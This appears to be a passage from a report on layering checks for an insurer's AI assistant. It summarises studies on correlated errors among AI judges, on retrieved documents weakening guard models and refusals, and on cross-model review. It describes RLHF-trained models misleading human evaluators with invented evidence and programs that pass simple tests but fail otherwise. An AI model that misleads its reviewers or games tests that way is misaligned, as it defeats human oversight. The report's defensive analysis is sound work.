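For the three frontier models, the correlation ρ was 0.56, so they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of five small open models, each used with two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21, so its ten votes provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. The number of equivalent independent judges doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how good the judges are. The majority vote of the three frontier models was 93.3% accurate, barely above their individual average of 92%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, less often than the average judge, at 71%.

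Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If a reference answer is wrong, several accurate models will appear to make the same error. This could exaggerate the correlation among them in both studies, because bad labels would account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Errors overlapped less in other tests. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined models that judge whether an AI agent's work meets a list of criteria. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. If overlap is the number of cases both judges get wrong divided by the number either gets wrong, and the judges err equally often, a second judge would miss about 28% of the first one's errors in research and 34% in coding. Those rates are much lower than 60%, but still higher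 than they would be if the judges erred independently, unless each judge is wrong that often overall.

A second model can therefore be useful, even if an organisation can't multiply the miss rates. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

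The study has weaknesses. Song excluded one run of doubtful origin and could not verify the remaining records of same-model reviews. Even if the results are right, the best pair of different models missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

### Retrieval and guardrails

The calculations so far treat each layer's miss rate as fixed, but adding one remedy can make another less effective. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five guard models 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search. Harmless passages don't make a harmful question acceptable, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% changed, from 3% to 24% depending on the model, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. When the guard models checked answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers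 labelled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

A single passage caused most of the effect. About 14% of verdicts changed on harmless questions that guard models often mistake for harmful ones, but two thirds of those changes corrected a mistake. Encyclopedic text seems to push guard models towards "safe", which prevents some false alarms but also makes them miss some real harm. Few of the insurer's customers ask harmful questions, so retrieved text could make its guardrail more accurate overall but worse at catching real harm.

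Two simple fixes helped little. When the larger of the two OpenAI models tested reasoned more intensively, the share of verdicts that changed fell by only about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guard models to ignore the passages reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions went from a right verdict to a wrong one.

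The insurer could instead leave the retrieved passages out of the safety classifier's input, since the classifier can usually judge a question and answer without them. The grounding check still needs the passages, so the two checks should run separately.

### Retrieval and refusals

Retrieval can also weaken the refusals that a model learned in fine-tuning. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without Wikipedia passages. Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions. With documents that two automatic judges classified as safe, the rate was 7.9%. The rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it fell from 3.4% to 2.2% for Gemma-7B.

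In the cases that An and colleagues examined, models either used harmless information in a harmful way or added knowledge from their training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources. They used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers, so its errors affect the exact rates.

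Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes by choosing the documents themselves. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions in four conditions. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, which here is usually the undesirable result:

| Model | No documents | A document holds the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Random harmless documents |
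|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three safety classifiers also judged the answers. By majority vote, every model was least safe when a document contained the harmful answer. When documents were only on the topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as without documents, or less often; Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. Answers were safest with random documents, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. But part of that safety came from answers stating that the documents lacked the information, without objecting to the request.

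These results define the danger more precisely than the study by An and colleagues did. The insurer should worry most about documents that directly answer a harmful question, such as an internal manual on how fraudsters fake receipts. It can keep that manual out of the collection searched to answer customers' questions. It would still need to test its own model with ordinary policy documents, because the effect of text that is only related to a harmful question varies so much. All five models were small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

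### Fine-tuning, citations and human review

Preference training rewards answers that people approve of, including some wrong ones, so it can make errors harder for a reviewer to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two models with seven billion weights each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

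Preference training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. Although nobody had intended the models to mislead anyone, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence after training. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass the evaluators' simple tests but fail on other inputs.

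Training can still reduce the number of errors that get through if it also makes the model more accurate. Suppose it halves the wrong answers from 10 to 5 in 100, but reviewers accept 65% of them instead of 41%. The number that get through then falls from 4.1 to 3.3 in 100, a drop of only about 20%, even though the model makes half as many errors.

The models in that experiment are old and small, but a newer study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), found a related problem. It tested whether models' justifications help people and automatic raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models and five benchmarks, post-training and larger size greatly improved accuracy but didn't make the justifications more useful for this purpose, and sometimes made them less useful, especially for wrong answers. Changing their style or expressed confidence didn't help either.

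Retrieval lets a model cite its sources, but people may trust a citation without checking it. In the small pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, participants accepted unhedged answers almost as often with an unrelated citation as with a supporting one. The study included no answers without citations, so it can't show how much trust a citation adds. A dated quotation next to the answer would at least let the insurer's reviewer check the answer without opening a link.

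### Layers that differ in kind

The best reply to this pessimism is that layers need not find the same cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

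Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. Two layers can therefore do better than independence if each is good at the cases that the other finds hard. Suppose the insurer combines the model-based check from the first example, which misses 2% of easy errors and 82% of hard ones, with a second check that also misses 10% overall:

| Second check | Misses of easy errors | Misses of hard errors | Both checks miss |
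|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 2% | 82% | 6.76% |
| Lookup with unrelated misses | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Lookup that is best on hard errors | 11% | 1% | 0.28% |

With either lookup, two layers give the insurer a better result than four similar layers would (4.5%). The figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a lookup to have different weaknesses. If the insurer's claims system stores the current excess for TG-204 as a number, software can compare it with the answer and reject €500, regardless of the model's confidence or the content of the retrieved page.

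Functional diversity is the engineering term for combining checks that work in different ways. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft that estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. With language models, running a program on test inputs checks it in a different way from having another model read it, and phoning the claims department checks an answer in a different way from searching the same collection again.

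Checking a language model with another type of software does not always catch its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as judges of whether texts met set criteria. The language models made nearly all the confident errors that one decision model made, even when they used more reasoning. The researchers could not tell whether this came from similar training, unstated conventions in the criteria or disagreement among the human raters. The source of a check's information may matter more than how the check processes it.

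Even a different source can contain the same error. If one employee enters each new excess in both the policy document and the claims system, a typing error will appear in both. Two websites that copied the same press release provide only one piece of evidence. The lookup also depends on the right plan code, so it would approve the excess for TG-204 if the assistant had confused that plan with TG-240. It can't check whether the answer left out an exception unless the database includes that exception.

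Tests can lose their independence through training. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. After this training, the model's wrong programs more often convinced people, who also relied on a few simple tests. Developers can prevent some of this by keeping a set of harder tests out of training.

Building different layers also takes money and effort that might achieve more elsewhere. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because diversity would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps prevent errors. The insurer may gain more by deleting the 2024 terms than by adding a fifth check on answers that quote them.

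The insurer can measure how much its layers overlap by giving each layer the same 200 wrong answers separately, including those an earlier layer would normally stop. If two layers each miss 20, about two answers should escape both if the misses are independent, compared with 13 or 14 if they overlap as much as in the first example. The 200 answers should come from a random sample that specialists have checked thoroughly against the claims system. Customer complaints would be a poor source, because a customer who receives a plausible wrong figure may never complain.
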